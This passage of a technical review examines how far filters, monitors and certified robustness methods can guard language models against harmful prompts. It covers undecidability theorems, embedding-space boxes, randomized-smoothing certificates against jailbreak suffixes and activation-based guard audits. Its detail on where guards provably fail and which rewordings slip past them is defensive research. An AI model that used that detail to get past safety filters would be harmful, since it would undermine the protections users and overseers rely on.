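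The assumption that a prompt filter is much faster than the model is realistic, because companies want guards that add little cost or delay. The model in the theorem is much less realistic. Each result shows only that *some* model defeats the filters, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may behave in a contrived way. The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good reply for a regulator who distrusts a developer, but it has less force for a company that trained the model and can examine it.

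The result about outputs needs an even more artificial setting. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to judge, so they consider harm that is hard to judge. Their proof constructs, along with the model, a measure of harm under which a text is harmful because of what its hidden puzzle contains. The proof shows that some definitions of harm defeat every efficient output filter, but it gives no reason to think that "instructions for making a nerve agent" is one of them.

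Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals, so it does not support their broad conclusion that developers must devote at least as much to safety as to capability. Anthropic's linear probe takes little compute but reads the model's own activations, so the theorem does not apply to it. This does not establish whether a probe would detect a hidden request.

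The cryptographic assumptions are also unproven. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether repeated squaring is affected. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on other problems, including one that may withstand quantum computers, but the 2025 proof uses repeated squaring.

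### Limits on length and average error

Real language models stop at some maximum length, so they are not full, and the theorem of Amer and colleagues does not apply to them. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, and every finite set is decidable. An exact guard could be a table with the right verdict for each output.

For replies of twenty tokens, the table would have about 10⁹⁴ rows, and somebody would have to fill them in correctly. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the exact guard for it. If one could, anybody could decide whether a text is forbidden by producing the guard for its length and running it on the text. This doesn't show that the exact guard for any particular system is impossible to build, or even hard to compute. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that undecidability doesn't strictly apply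 to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

The theorem also puts no lower limit on a guard's average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any δ > 0, some finite list of outputs has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted text with probability below δ. With δ = 0.001, the guard would still wrongly block infinitely many texts under an undecidable policy, but together they would make up fewer than one output in a thousand.

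Knowing that such a guard exists is not enough to build one. The list would be enormous because long replies seldom repeat, and no single algorithm can supply the right verdicts for every possible list. Still, the argument shows that a low measured error rate is compatible with the theorem, so the theorem is no reason to dismiss measurements of deployed guards.

Attackers make the average error less informative. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage such an output causes. The expected damage per use is then at least ασλ, however low the average error is. If one use in a million is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected damage is at least one cent per use, or $10,000 a day for a service with a million daily uses.

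Amer and colleagues recommend replacing rules of the form "never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. They also object to treating excessive blocking as harmless, since a blocked text might have contained a warning or a remedy. A sound guard that also passed every permitted text that might turn out to be indispensable would have to be exact. A weaker requirement, that at least one useful answer gets through for each need, may well be achievable.

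### Stopping actions instead of judging texts

A guard has to judge a program before it runs, whereas a *monitor* watches the program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. For a monitor, the policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if this set is decidable.

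A monitor can always enforce a ban on named actions exactly while a program runs, because it only has to check whether the next action is on the list. It can let the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture search indefinitely and step in only if the program tries to delete the files, so nobody has to predict whether that will happen. No guard can enforce the same ban exactly by reading programs in advance.

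The monitor must see every action and be able to stop it, which is hard to ensure when software may find unexpected routes to the outside world. Someone must also choose the banned actions carefully, since a ban on deleting files also stops a program from deleting its own temporary files.

Monitoring helps much less when the harm lies in a text. If the forbidden act is sending a message from some set B, the monitor must decide whether each message is in B before allowing it. When B is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, and are dangerous because of what they write. If another program later runs that file under a monitor, the monitor can still stop a banned action. But a chatbot's reply goes straight to a person, whose actions no monitor can observe or stop.

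## Certified neighbourhoods of sentences in embedding space

A rule about what texts mean may be undecidable, but a program can easily compute a sentence's vector and check whether it lies inside a region of embedding space. Such regions also work with the verifiers that researchers built for images.

Researchers apply these verifiers to text by splitting a guard into two parts. An encoder E turns a sentence s into a vector E(s), and a small classifier N gives that vector a label, such as "medical question" or "other". The verifier takes a region around E(s) and tries to prove that N gives the same label throughout. If the region contained every rewording of a dangerous question, the proof would show that no rewording could get past the guard.

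### A small cube around one sentence

The simplest region is the counterpart of the pixel ball. It contains every vector whose coordinates each differ from those of E(s) by at most ε, so it is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

Casadio and colleagues tested such cubes on two datasets, each containing one kind of question that a chatbot should recognise however people phrase it. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, more or less directly, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other dataset has 2,917 questions, 1,417 of them medical. A guard against harmful requests also has to recognise one kind of question in many wordings, although neither dataset consists of harmful requests.

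The vectors in these tests have 30 coordinates, so a cube with ε = 0.005 has a volume of 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The verifier ERAN proved that the classifier gives the right label throughout 88.7% of these cubes for the robot questions and 97.9% for the medical ones.

The proofs were valid, but the cubes contained almost nothing that a user might type. To measure this, the researchers altered the questions with misspellings, missing words, changes of word order and, for the medical set, rephrasings by a language model. Of the 144,500 altered robot questions, 2,821 fell inside any of the cubes, as did 10 of the 11,209 altered medical questions.

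Larger cubes contain more sentences, but they also contain more vectors that the classifier labels differently. The table shows the trade-off for a classifier with ordinary training. Its last two rows describe boxes that Casadio and colleagues built from altered sentences.

| Region around each question | Question set | Regions proved by ERAN | Altered questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | Robot | 88.7% | 2.0% |
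| Cube, ε = 0.005 | Medical | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | Robot | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | Medical | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around word-level edits | Robot | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Box around rephrasings | Medical | 50.1% | 28.7% |

ERAN is incomplete, so some of the properties it failed to prove may be true. Marabou, which is complete, verified 38.0% of the larger medical cubes but only 1.8% of the larger robot cubes.

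### Boxes built from rewordings

A cube extends equally far in every direction, whether or not any rewording lies that way. Casadio and colleagues instead let the rewordings determine the shape. Their method has five steps, which they run with a tool called ANTONIO from their earlier work:

1. Alter each question many times.
2. Embed the question and its altered versions.
3. Draw a box around the vectors.
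4. Train the classifier to give one label throughout the box.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that it does.

For example, the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has six word-level variations, including "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" Embedding the original and its variations gives seven vectors. The box runs from their smallest to their largest value in each coordinate.

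Such a box can be mostly empty. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (1, 1), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9) lie almost on a diagonal line, but the box around them has an area of 2 × 1.9 = 3.8. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, a long, thin box with an area of about 0.39 contains the same points. Casadio and colleagues find the best rotation with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

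The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around the points, would fit better still. But its computation time grows roughly as p to the power m/2 for p points in m dimensions. For seven points in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion.

During training, the researchers searched each box for vectors that the classifier got badly wrong and trained the classifier on them. Using Marabou as the verifier, they then certified 45.1% of the robot boxes and 82.2% of the medical boxes. For the same two classifiers, Marabou certified only 12.2% of the robot cubes and 57.5% of the medical cubes with ε = 0.05. Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, certified 88.4% of the medical boxes.

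Adding altered sentences to the training data did not help. For the medical boxes, it lowered the share that Marabou could prove from 61.6% to 38.2%, probably because a proof has to cover the space between sentences, where there are no ordinary training examples.

The boxes help more with proofs than with coverage. On the medical set, they contain 3,222 of the altered questions, only 28 more than the larger cubes do. On the robot set, coverage rises from 38.5% to 47.7%, although the boxes fill less than 10⁻²² percent of the space that the training questions span. Kezins and colleagues draw similar boxes around the activations of harmful prompts.

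### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between the region a verifier checks and the sentences the region is supposed to represent. The mismatch arises because the region includes empty space between sentences, and because an encoder may put a sentence with a different meaning inside it.

In the paper's example from the robot questions, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If both vectors lie in a verified box, the verifier has proved that the classifier will get the second question wrong.

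The researchers call this an *embedding error* and recommend reporting it alongside *verifiability*, the share of regions that the verifier can prove, and *generalisability*, the share of new rewordings that fall inside the regions. In terms of fidelity, low generalisability means that the regions miss cases they should cover, and embedding errors mean that the regions include cases they should exclude.

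How much an embedding error matters depends on which class the box represents. A harmless question that lands in a box meant for dangerous ones is blocked unnecessarily, but a dangerous question that lands in a box meant for safe ones gets through the guard and is certified as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the guard has to catch.

The coverage figures also make the method look more effective than it is. They count sentences in all the boxes, including those the verifier could not prove. One very large region had a generalisability of 50.9% but a verifiability of zero. The researchers also made the test sentences with the same kinds of edits they used to draw the boxes. An attacker's unusually worded sentences may fall outside the boxes much more often.

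Results also depend heavily on the encoder. Two larger encoders produced boxes with more than 10⁵⁰ times the volume. A classifier trained to give one label throughout the largest encoder's boxes caught 99.8% of the robot questions in the test set, but it also flagged many unrelated questions because the boxes were so large. Only 60.2% of the questions it flagged were about the chatbot's identity, down from 96.7% before this training.

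The verifier checks only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and takes the encoder's output as given. Even the smallest encoder has 22 million parameters. For a sentence already typed, the proof adds little, because a program must embed the sentence to see whether it lies in a verified box, and can then run the classifier on it. The proof is useful as a guarantee about sentences that nobody has tried yet, but nobody can list those sentences, because there is no way to run the encoder backwards from a region to the texts inside it.

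### Proof by random masking

*Randomized smoothing* avoids embedding space and works with any classifier, however large. The guard makes many copies of a prompt, hides or changes some tokens at random in each copy, and averages the classifier's verdicts. A change to a few tokens affects only some of the copies, which limits how far the average can move.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply this to detectors of harmful prompts. Let f(z) be the detector's score for a text z, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The guard hides each token of the prompt x with probability β, and g(x) is the average score of the resulting texts. It blocks the prompt if g(x) is at least τ.

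Suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens and so turns x into x′. With probability β^d, the masking hides all d of the replaced tokens. The masked copies of x and x′ are then identical, and the detector has to give them the same score. In every other case, we assume the worst, which is that the score falls from 1 to 0. This gives

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

Suppose a guard blocks at τ = 0.5, hides 90% of tokens and gives some harmful prompt an average score of 0.95. If an attacker changes five tokens, the score is still at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.54, so the guard blocks the new prompt whatever the five tokens are. With six changed tokens, the lower bound falls to 0.48, so the certificate no longer guarantees a block.

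This guard leaves only about two tokens visible in a prompt of twenty, too few for most detectors to recognise a harmful request. If the guard instead hides only 25% of tokens, a single change can lower the score by 0.75, so even a perfect score of 1 could fall to 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, masking can certify a prompt only if it hides each token more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by lowering the threshold instead. They hide only 10% of tokens but set τ to 0.000046, so the guard blocks a prompt if the detector flags about 46 in a million copies. The formula then allows at most four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ is above the threshold and 0.1⁵ is below it. On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, they could certify an average of 2.00 changes with GPT-4o as the detector, 1.82 with Llama-3-8B and 1.00 with Vicuna-7B. Replacing tokens at random instead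 of hiding them gave similar results, such as 2.02 for GPT-4o.

Each certificate takes a million samples and holds with 99% confidence, because the average score is an estimate. The very low threshold is a greater concern. Chen and colleagues chose it using a set of harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on separate ones. In tests on six configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero.

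The certificates look stronger against attacks that add text to the end of a prompt. For these attacks, the researchers left the first ten tokens alone and masked only the rest, including some padding. With Llama-3-8B, they certified an average of 6.57 changes to that part when they hid 25% of its tokens and 12.35 when they hid 50%. When they hid all of it, the number became infinite because the detector no longer received anything the attacker changed, which means a guard can get an unlimited certificate by ignoring most of the prompt.

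### Two claims of larger certificates

Later methods are designed to hide fewer words while keeping the certificate. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden words with synonyms, so each copy is still a readable sentence. It then embeds the copies, keeps only the largest cluster and takes a majority vote.

If a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them and the attacker changes d, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

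Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two possible labels, the certificate holds if the winning label's share of the vote exceeds 0.5 + γΔ. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much the refilled sentences can still affect the result.

For a text of five words with three kept and one changed, Δ is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The winning label would need more than 110% of the vote if γ = 1, which is impossible, and more than 80% if γ = 0.5. The certificate therefore depends on γ, and a typical value of γ is not enough because the attacker will choose the words that do the most damage.

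Wang and colleagues also use a language model to cut each text down to its most informative words, and count changes to this shortened text. One changed word in the original could alter which words the model keeps, so a guarantee of safety against three changes to the shortened text does not cover three changes to what the user typed.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certificates, averaging 14.6 tokens against one type of attack, while keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy. These figures cannot be right as general guarantees, because even a single token changed by an attacker appears in 70% of the copies. A detector that reacts to that token can change its verdict on all of those copies, and therefore the majority verdict.

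The mistake is in the theorem, which requires the winning label to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies that contain no changed token. The last line of its proof gives 2(1 − ρ) instead. With one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the theorem requires a lead of 0.4 and the proof requires 1.4, which is impossible because vote shares add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence reduced the success rate of the same attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That measurement does not rely on the theorem, but it is evidence about the attacks they tried, not a certificate.

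### Changed words and changed meaning

Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only sentences within a set number of word changes, and that number is a poor guide to meaning. If it guarantees that the guard will block "How can I kill a person?" after any one-word change, it also guarantees that the guard will block the harmless question "How can I kill a process?" A certificate for one or two changes also does not cover "What would reliably end someone's life?", although it is close in meaning to the first question.

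Chen and colleagues express this limit as K, the smallest number of tokens whose removal eliminates the harmful meaning. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, K is 2. A guard that is always right can be certified for at most K − 1 changes, because some set of K changes makes the request harmless, and the guard should then let it through.

The masking formula leads to the same limit. Masking hides all K crucial tokens with probability β^K. A detector that flags only texts with a visible harmful meaning gives those copies a score of 0, so its average score is at most 1 − β^K. With d = K, the formula then gives a lower limit of 0. To certify K changes, the detector would have to flag texts that no longer contain the harmful part.

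The researchers estimated K for each of the 50 AdvBench requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The certificates for GPT-4o, at about 2.0, are therefore close to the largest that an accurate guard could have. Better mathematics would hardly improve them on these short requests, because the limit comes from measuring distance by counting tokens.

### Comparing paraphrases with negations

Distances between embeddings might follow meaning more closely than word counts do. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes a direct test of this for individual sentences. The tester lists some edits that preserve a sentence's meaning and some that change it, and embeds them all. Let R_inv be the distance from the sentence to the farthest meaning-preserving edit, and R_sig the distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit. The *selective gap* is

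Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv².

This Δ is unrelated to the one in *CluCERT*. If the gap is positive, some ball around the sentence contains all the listed paraphrases and none of the listed changes of meaning. Suppose instead that a paraphrase lies at distance 0.6 and a negation at distance 0.3. The gap is then 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27, and every ball around the sentence that contains the paraphrase also contains the negation. If a verifier proves that the classifier assigns one label throughout such a ball, it has proved that the classifier gives the sentence and its negation the same label.

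Koomullil ran the test on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a general question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked them. The gap was positive, meaning that a ball could separate the paraphrases from the edits, for only 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder and 20% with an open encoder.

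The result depends on the kind of edit. The table gives figures for the OpenAI encoder, from a breakdown Koomullil made after seeing the overall result.

| Edits that preserve meaning | Edits that change meaning | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Different person, place or thing | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Different person, place or thing | 91.3% |
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
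| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Full paraphrase | One changed detail, such as a date | 45.0% |

Koomullil's explanation is that encoders place short questions largely by their surface form, so a paraphrase that rearranges the whole question can land farther from the original than a negation that adds one word. This is a problem for guards because attackers can rewrite a request completely. Researchers can also count how often a deployed guard changes its verdict after a rewording. This needs no measure of distance, but it gives an error rate instead of a proof.

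Longer texts gave the opposite result. The gap was positive for all 64 paragraphs of around 110 tokens with the OpenAI encoder, and for 63 of them with the open one. This is surprising because changing one detail alters a much smaller share of a paragraph than of a short question. With full paraphrases and one changed detail, the median gap was 0.465. Because these vectors have length 1, the nearest changed version must then have a cosine similarity below about 0.77 with the original, which is low for two paragraphs that differ in one fact. The edited paragraphs may have differed from the originals in other ways, such as length. Someone should repeat the experiment with tightly controlled edits before relying on the result.

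A positive gap also covers only the edits on the lists. Adding a paraphrase can never lower R_inv, and adding a change of meaning can never raise R_sig, so the gap can shrink as the lists grow but never widen. An attacker may find a paraphrase that lies farther away than any the tester thought of.

A negative gap rules out balls centred on the sentence, but other shapes may still work. A rotated box can be long in the direction of the paraphrase and thin in the direction of the negation. To draw one, someone has to decide which edits preserve the meaning, and that depends on what the guard is for. Casadio and colleagues included "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" among the robot questions because it is still a question about the chatbot's identity. They left negations out of the medical set, where adding one would change "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening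 knee".

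## Boxes and Gaussian mixtures around harmful activations

The encoders in those experiments are general-purpose networks that were not trained to recognise harmful prompts. A guard's own last layer may be a better place to define a region, because training has already separated harmful and harmless prompts there. Kezins and colleagues ran known harmful prompts through a guard, recorded each prompt's last-layer activation, and drew a region around these activations. They define harm as this region and ask whether the guard flags every vector in it.

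As with those encoders, a large network turns the prompt into a vector, here the activation x with d coordinates. A small classifier, called the *head*, then computes the score

f(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of d learned weights and b is a learned offset. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The guard flags the prompt if the score exceeds the threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues verify only the head.

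### The lowest score in a box

The sigmoid rises whenever z rises, so the lowest score in a region occurs where z = w · x + b is lowest. In a box, each coordinate xᵢ can take any value between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, regardless of the others. We can therefore minimise each term wᵢxᵢ separately. If wᵢ is positive, the smallest value is at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is at uᵢ. This gives

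z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

These choices pick out one corner of the box. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the head flags every vector in the box. If not, the corner is a counterexample. The calculation is exact and needs only one step per coordinate, so the verifier never returns "unknown".

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the offset is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful prompts have the activations (0.5, −1) and (2, 1.5). Their values of z are 2 and 2.5, which give scores of 0.88 and 0.92, so the guard flags both. The box around them runs from 0.5 to 2 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1.5 in the second. Its worst corner is (0.5, 1.5), where there is no prompt. At that corner z is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the score is about 0.38, which is below the threshold, so the box fails.

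Rotating the box, as Casadio and colleagues did with sentence embeddings, solves the problem here. If one axis runs along the line through the two samples, the box shrinks to the segment between them. The box no longer includes the empty corner, so its lowest z is now 2, at the first sample. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the formula still works.

With more samples, the rotated box has some width in every direction and again has empty corners. A box in 768 dimensions, the size of the standard BERT model's activations, has more than 10²³⁰ corners. The worst corner combines the worst value on every axis, which a real prompt is very unlikely to do.

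We can estimate how extreme that corner is by assuming that the coordinates are independent, normally distributed and equally important to the score. Among 10,000 samples, the most extreme value on each axis is then nearly four standard deviations from the average. These deviations add up at the worst corner, so its z is more than 100 standard deviations below the average z in 768 dimensions and nearly 250 below in 4,096. The lowest z among the real samples would be only about four standard deviations below average. In a trained guard, a few axes may account for most of the score, which would make the gap smaller. Still, a box can fail badly even when the guard flags every sample used to draw it.

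### Three guards and 10,000 toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues trained three guards, based on the small models BERT and GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. They used training data from *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025), a collection of 34,248 exchanges between people and language models, labelled using 12 categories of hazard.

Kezins and colleagues built the regions from a different dataset, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which contains 274,186 statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. About half are meant to be toxic, and 98.2% contain no slurs or swearing. Kezins and colleagues drew their final regions around 10,000 toxic records from this set. To measure fidelity, they drew regions around 9,900 of these records and tested the regions on the other 100 and on 100 harmless records.

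Each guard has two thresholds. The "optimal" one gives the best balance between catching harmful test prompts and passing harmless ones. The "pessimistic" one equals the lowest score of any harmful test prompt, so the guard catches all 100. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test prompts flagged, optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
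| Harmless test prompts flagged, optimal threshold | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Harmless test prompts flagged, pessimistic threshold | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Single box, either threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Several smaller boxes, either threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

The Llama box contained only 23% of the harmful test prompts, compared with 83% for the GPT-2 box. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the result. A new prompt falls outside the box if its value on even one axis is higher or lower than that of every sample used to draw the box. With 9,900 samples, the chance of this on any given axis is 2 in 9,901. If the axes were independent, a new prompt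 would land inside the box about 86% of the time in GPT-2's 768 dimensions but only 44% of the time in Llama's 4,096. Llama's actual figure may be lower than 44% because the rotation fits the box closely to the samples used to draw it.

Kezins and colleagues also grouped similar activations with a clustering algorithm and drew a smaller box around each group. For Llama, this raised the share of harmful test prompts inside the boxes to at most 28%, but lowered precision from 89% to about 64%.

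The single GPT-2 box has the opposite problem. Its precision was 56%, so at least 44 of the 100 harmless test prompts were inside the "harmful" region. To pass the test, the guard would have to flag those prompts too, so a more accurate guard could fail where a cruder one passed. The box was drawn from harmful samples alone, so nothing keeps harmless prompts out of it. A region learned from both safe and unsafe examples can account for where the harmless ones are.

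### Why the boxes failed

Some of the prompts used to draw the boxes already got past the guards. The lowest scores among the 10,000 prompts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the lowest thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. A single box around all the samples includes these prompts, so it had to fail. Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are real and not caused by empty space in the boxes. This is right for the single boxes, but it also means that running the guards on the 10,000 prompts was enough to find these failures, without any proof.

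Even the pessimistic threshold was almost certain to produce this result. By symmetry, a new harmful prompt has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 others drawn the same way. Among 10,000 prompts, we should expect about 100 to do so.

The failures of the smaller boxes are harder to interpret because the verdict alone doesn't show whether misclassified prompts or empty corners caused them. The clustering algorithm can leave isolated samples out of every group, so the low-scoring prompts may not be in any box.

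The convex hull would leave less empty space than a box. It was too expensive to compute for sentence embeddings, but with a linear head nobody needs to compute it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the samples, x = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ, where the λⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. Because z is linear apart from the offset,

z(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ z(xⱼ) ≥ minⱼ z(xⱼ).

An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so the lowest score in the hull belongs to one of the samples, and the hull passes exactly when every sample passes. Certifying the hull is therefore the same as running the head on the known harmful prompts, which is an ordinary test.

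If a sample fails, every region that contains it fails too. If all the samples pass, their hull passes, and a box around the hull can fail only because of the extra space it includes. A shape with dents or gaps passes exactly when its hull does, because a linear function has the same lowest value over a set of points as over their hull. Kezins and colleagues suggest that such shapes might fit the activations better, although the simple proof would no longer apply. A more elaborate shape could improve fidelity, but it still can't pass if it contains a failing sample.

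A certificate for the hull would also cover very few new prompts. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that in more than about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never lands inside the hull of earlier ones. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. For d = 768, that is more than 10¹¹². In their experiments on image networks, at most 14% of new images fell inside the hull even when they kept only 30 of the 512 coordinates. They also point out that networks can perform very well outside the hull, so a guard may handle new prompts there correctly, but the certificate would not guarantee it.

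Another doubt is that some of the 10,000 "known harmful" records may be harmless ones that the guards were right to pass. Hartvigsen and colleagues label a statement as toxic if GPT-3 wrote it after being given toxic examples to imitate. In a small check with 62 sets of toxic examples, human annotators agreed that the result was toxic for 67.7% of statements written by ordinary sampling, but for only 40.3% of those written by a method designed to fool a toxicity classifier.

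In one of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, a list of insults about women is followed by a reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area. The list is plainly sexist, but the reply is not. Whether the guard made a mistake depends on whether the policy covers what users write or only what the model answers.

### What the Gaussian mixture measures

A *Gaussian mixture* avoids the hard edges of a box by representing the harmful activations as K overlapping clouds, each densest at its centre and thinning out in every direction. Cloud c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how far the cloud spreads along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The weights sum to 1.

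The question is now what share of the mixture's probability lies on the flagged side of the threshold. A weighted sum of the coordinates of a Gaussian cloud has a normal distribution, so z for cloud c has mean w · μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The threshold τ corresponds to z = ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The total share flagged, or *coverage*, is

P = Σ_c π_c [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − (w · μ_c + b)) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))],

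where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

This example uses the earlier weights (2, −1) and threshold 0.5, with one cloud centred halfway between the two samples, at (1.25, 0.25). Each coordinate has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then z has a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8, so the coverage is about 95%. If we ignore the correlation, the variance becomes 5 and the calculated coverage falls to 84%, although the guard is the same.

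Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations for Llama because a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 samples. They warn that ignoring correlations may underestimate the spread, but the example shows that it can also overestimate it. It also makes Llama's 80% hard to compare with the figures for the other two guards, which do account for correlations.

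Coverage also doesn't match the results of the direct tests. Llama flagged all 100 harmful test prompts, although its coverage is only 80%. If its true detection rate were 80%, the chance of flagging all 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion. Choosing the threshold on the same prompts can't explain the gap, because a threshold set at the lowest of 100 scores should leave only about 1% of new prompts below it. BERT flagged 86% of the harmful test prompts, but its coverage is 55%. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the optimal threshold but the worst results on the test prompts.

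The likely reason is that the mixtures fit the activations poorly. BERT's mixture has only one Gaussian, and coverage of 55% means its average z is barely above the threshold. If most harmful prompts score slightly above the threshold and a few score far below it, a symmetrical bell curve will wrongly place nearly half of the harmful prompts below it. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that language model activations are roughly Gaussian except for a few extreme outliers. That study did not examine guards, but such outliers would be a problem for a mixture because they may include the prompts a guard misses most badly.

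A simpler way to estimate the same quantity is to count how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and for prompts drawn in the same way, the margin of error would be about one percentage point at most. Like the mixture's coverage, the estimate would describe toxic statements like those in *ToxiGen*, not harm in general.

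The higher coverage at the pessimistic threshold is also less impressive because that threshold flags many harmless prompts. BERT reaches 100% coverage but flags 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts, and GPT-2 reaches 98% but flags 83.

### Turning a failing activation back into a prompt

When a box fails, a developer will want to see a prompt that gets past the guard. Kezins and colleagues say that recovering such a prompt from the failing activation is "fundamentally impossible" because the whole text is compressed into a single vector.

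In principle, the last-token activation that a real prompt produces identifies that prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations, meaning that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random weights. The theorem covers models that read text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, but not BERT.

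Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations, but it needs the activation at every position in the text. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until the activation matches, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the activations at every position. A corner of a box gives only the activation at the last position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from that alone.

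An empty corner almost certainly has no prompt to recover. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out that prompts reach only a countable set of points in activation space, and they call every other point a "hole". Their theorems concern activations shifted by adding a vector, but the counting argument also applies to corners. A corner takes its coordinates from many different samples, so it is extremely unlikely to match a real prompt's activation.

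A failing box is still a concern because the head usually also misses vectors near the corner, and a prompt could land among them without hitting the corner exactly. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close real prompts can come to the points they study. A developer therefore can't tell from a failed box whether any prompt gets past the head, but can tell from the low-scoring prompts in the original 10,000, whose text is already available.

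### The method as an audit

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that neither the boxes nor the full covariance matrices work on large models, but they still consider the method useful for auditing. An auditor with access to the activations can apply it without changing the deployed guard and will get the same result every time. All their experiments, including training, took about four hours of GPU time. They advise treating the results for a deployed guard as sensitive, since attackers with access to the model could learn from them.

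A regulator would find repeatable checks useful, and an ordinary test on a fixed set of prompts already provides them. An ordinary computer can score 10,000 stored activations in less than a second, since this takes about 41 million multiplications. A box that passed would add a guarantee for unseen prompts whose activations fall inside it. Judging by the Llama box's 23% recall, that guarantee would cover less than a quarter of new harmful prompts from the same dataset.

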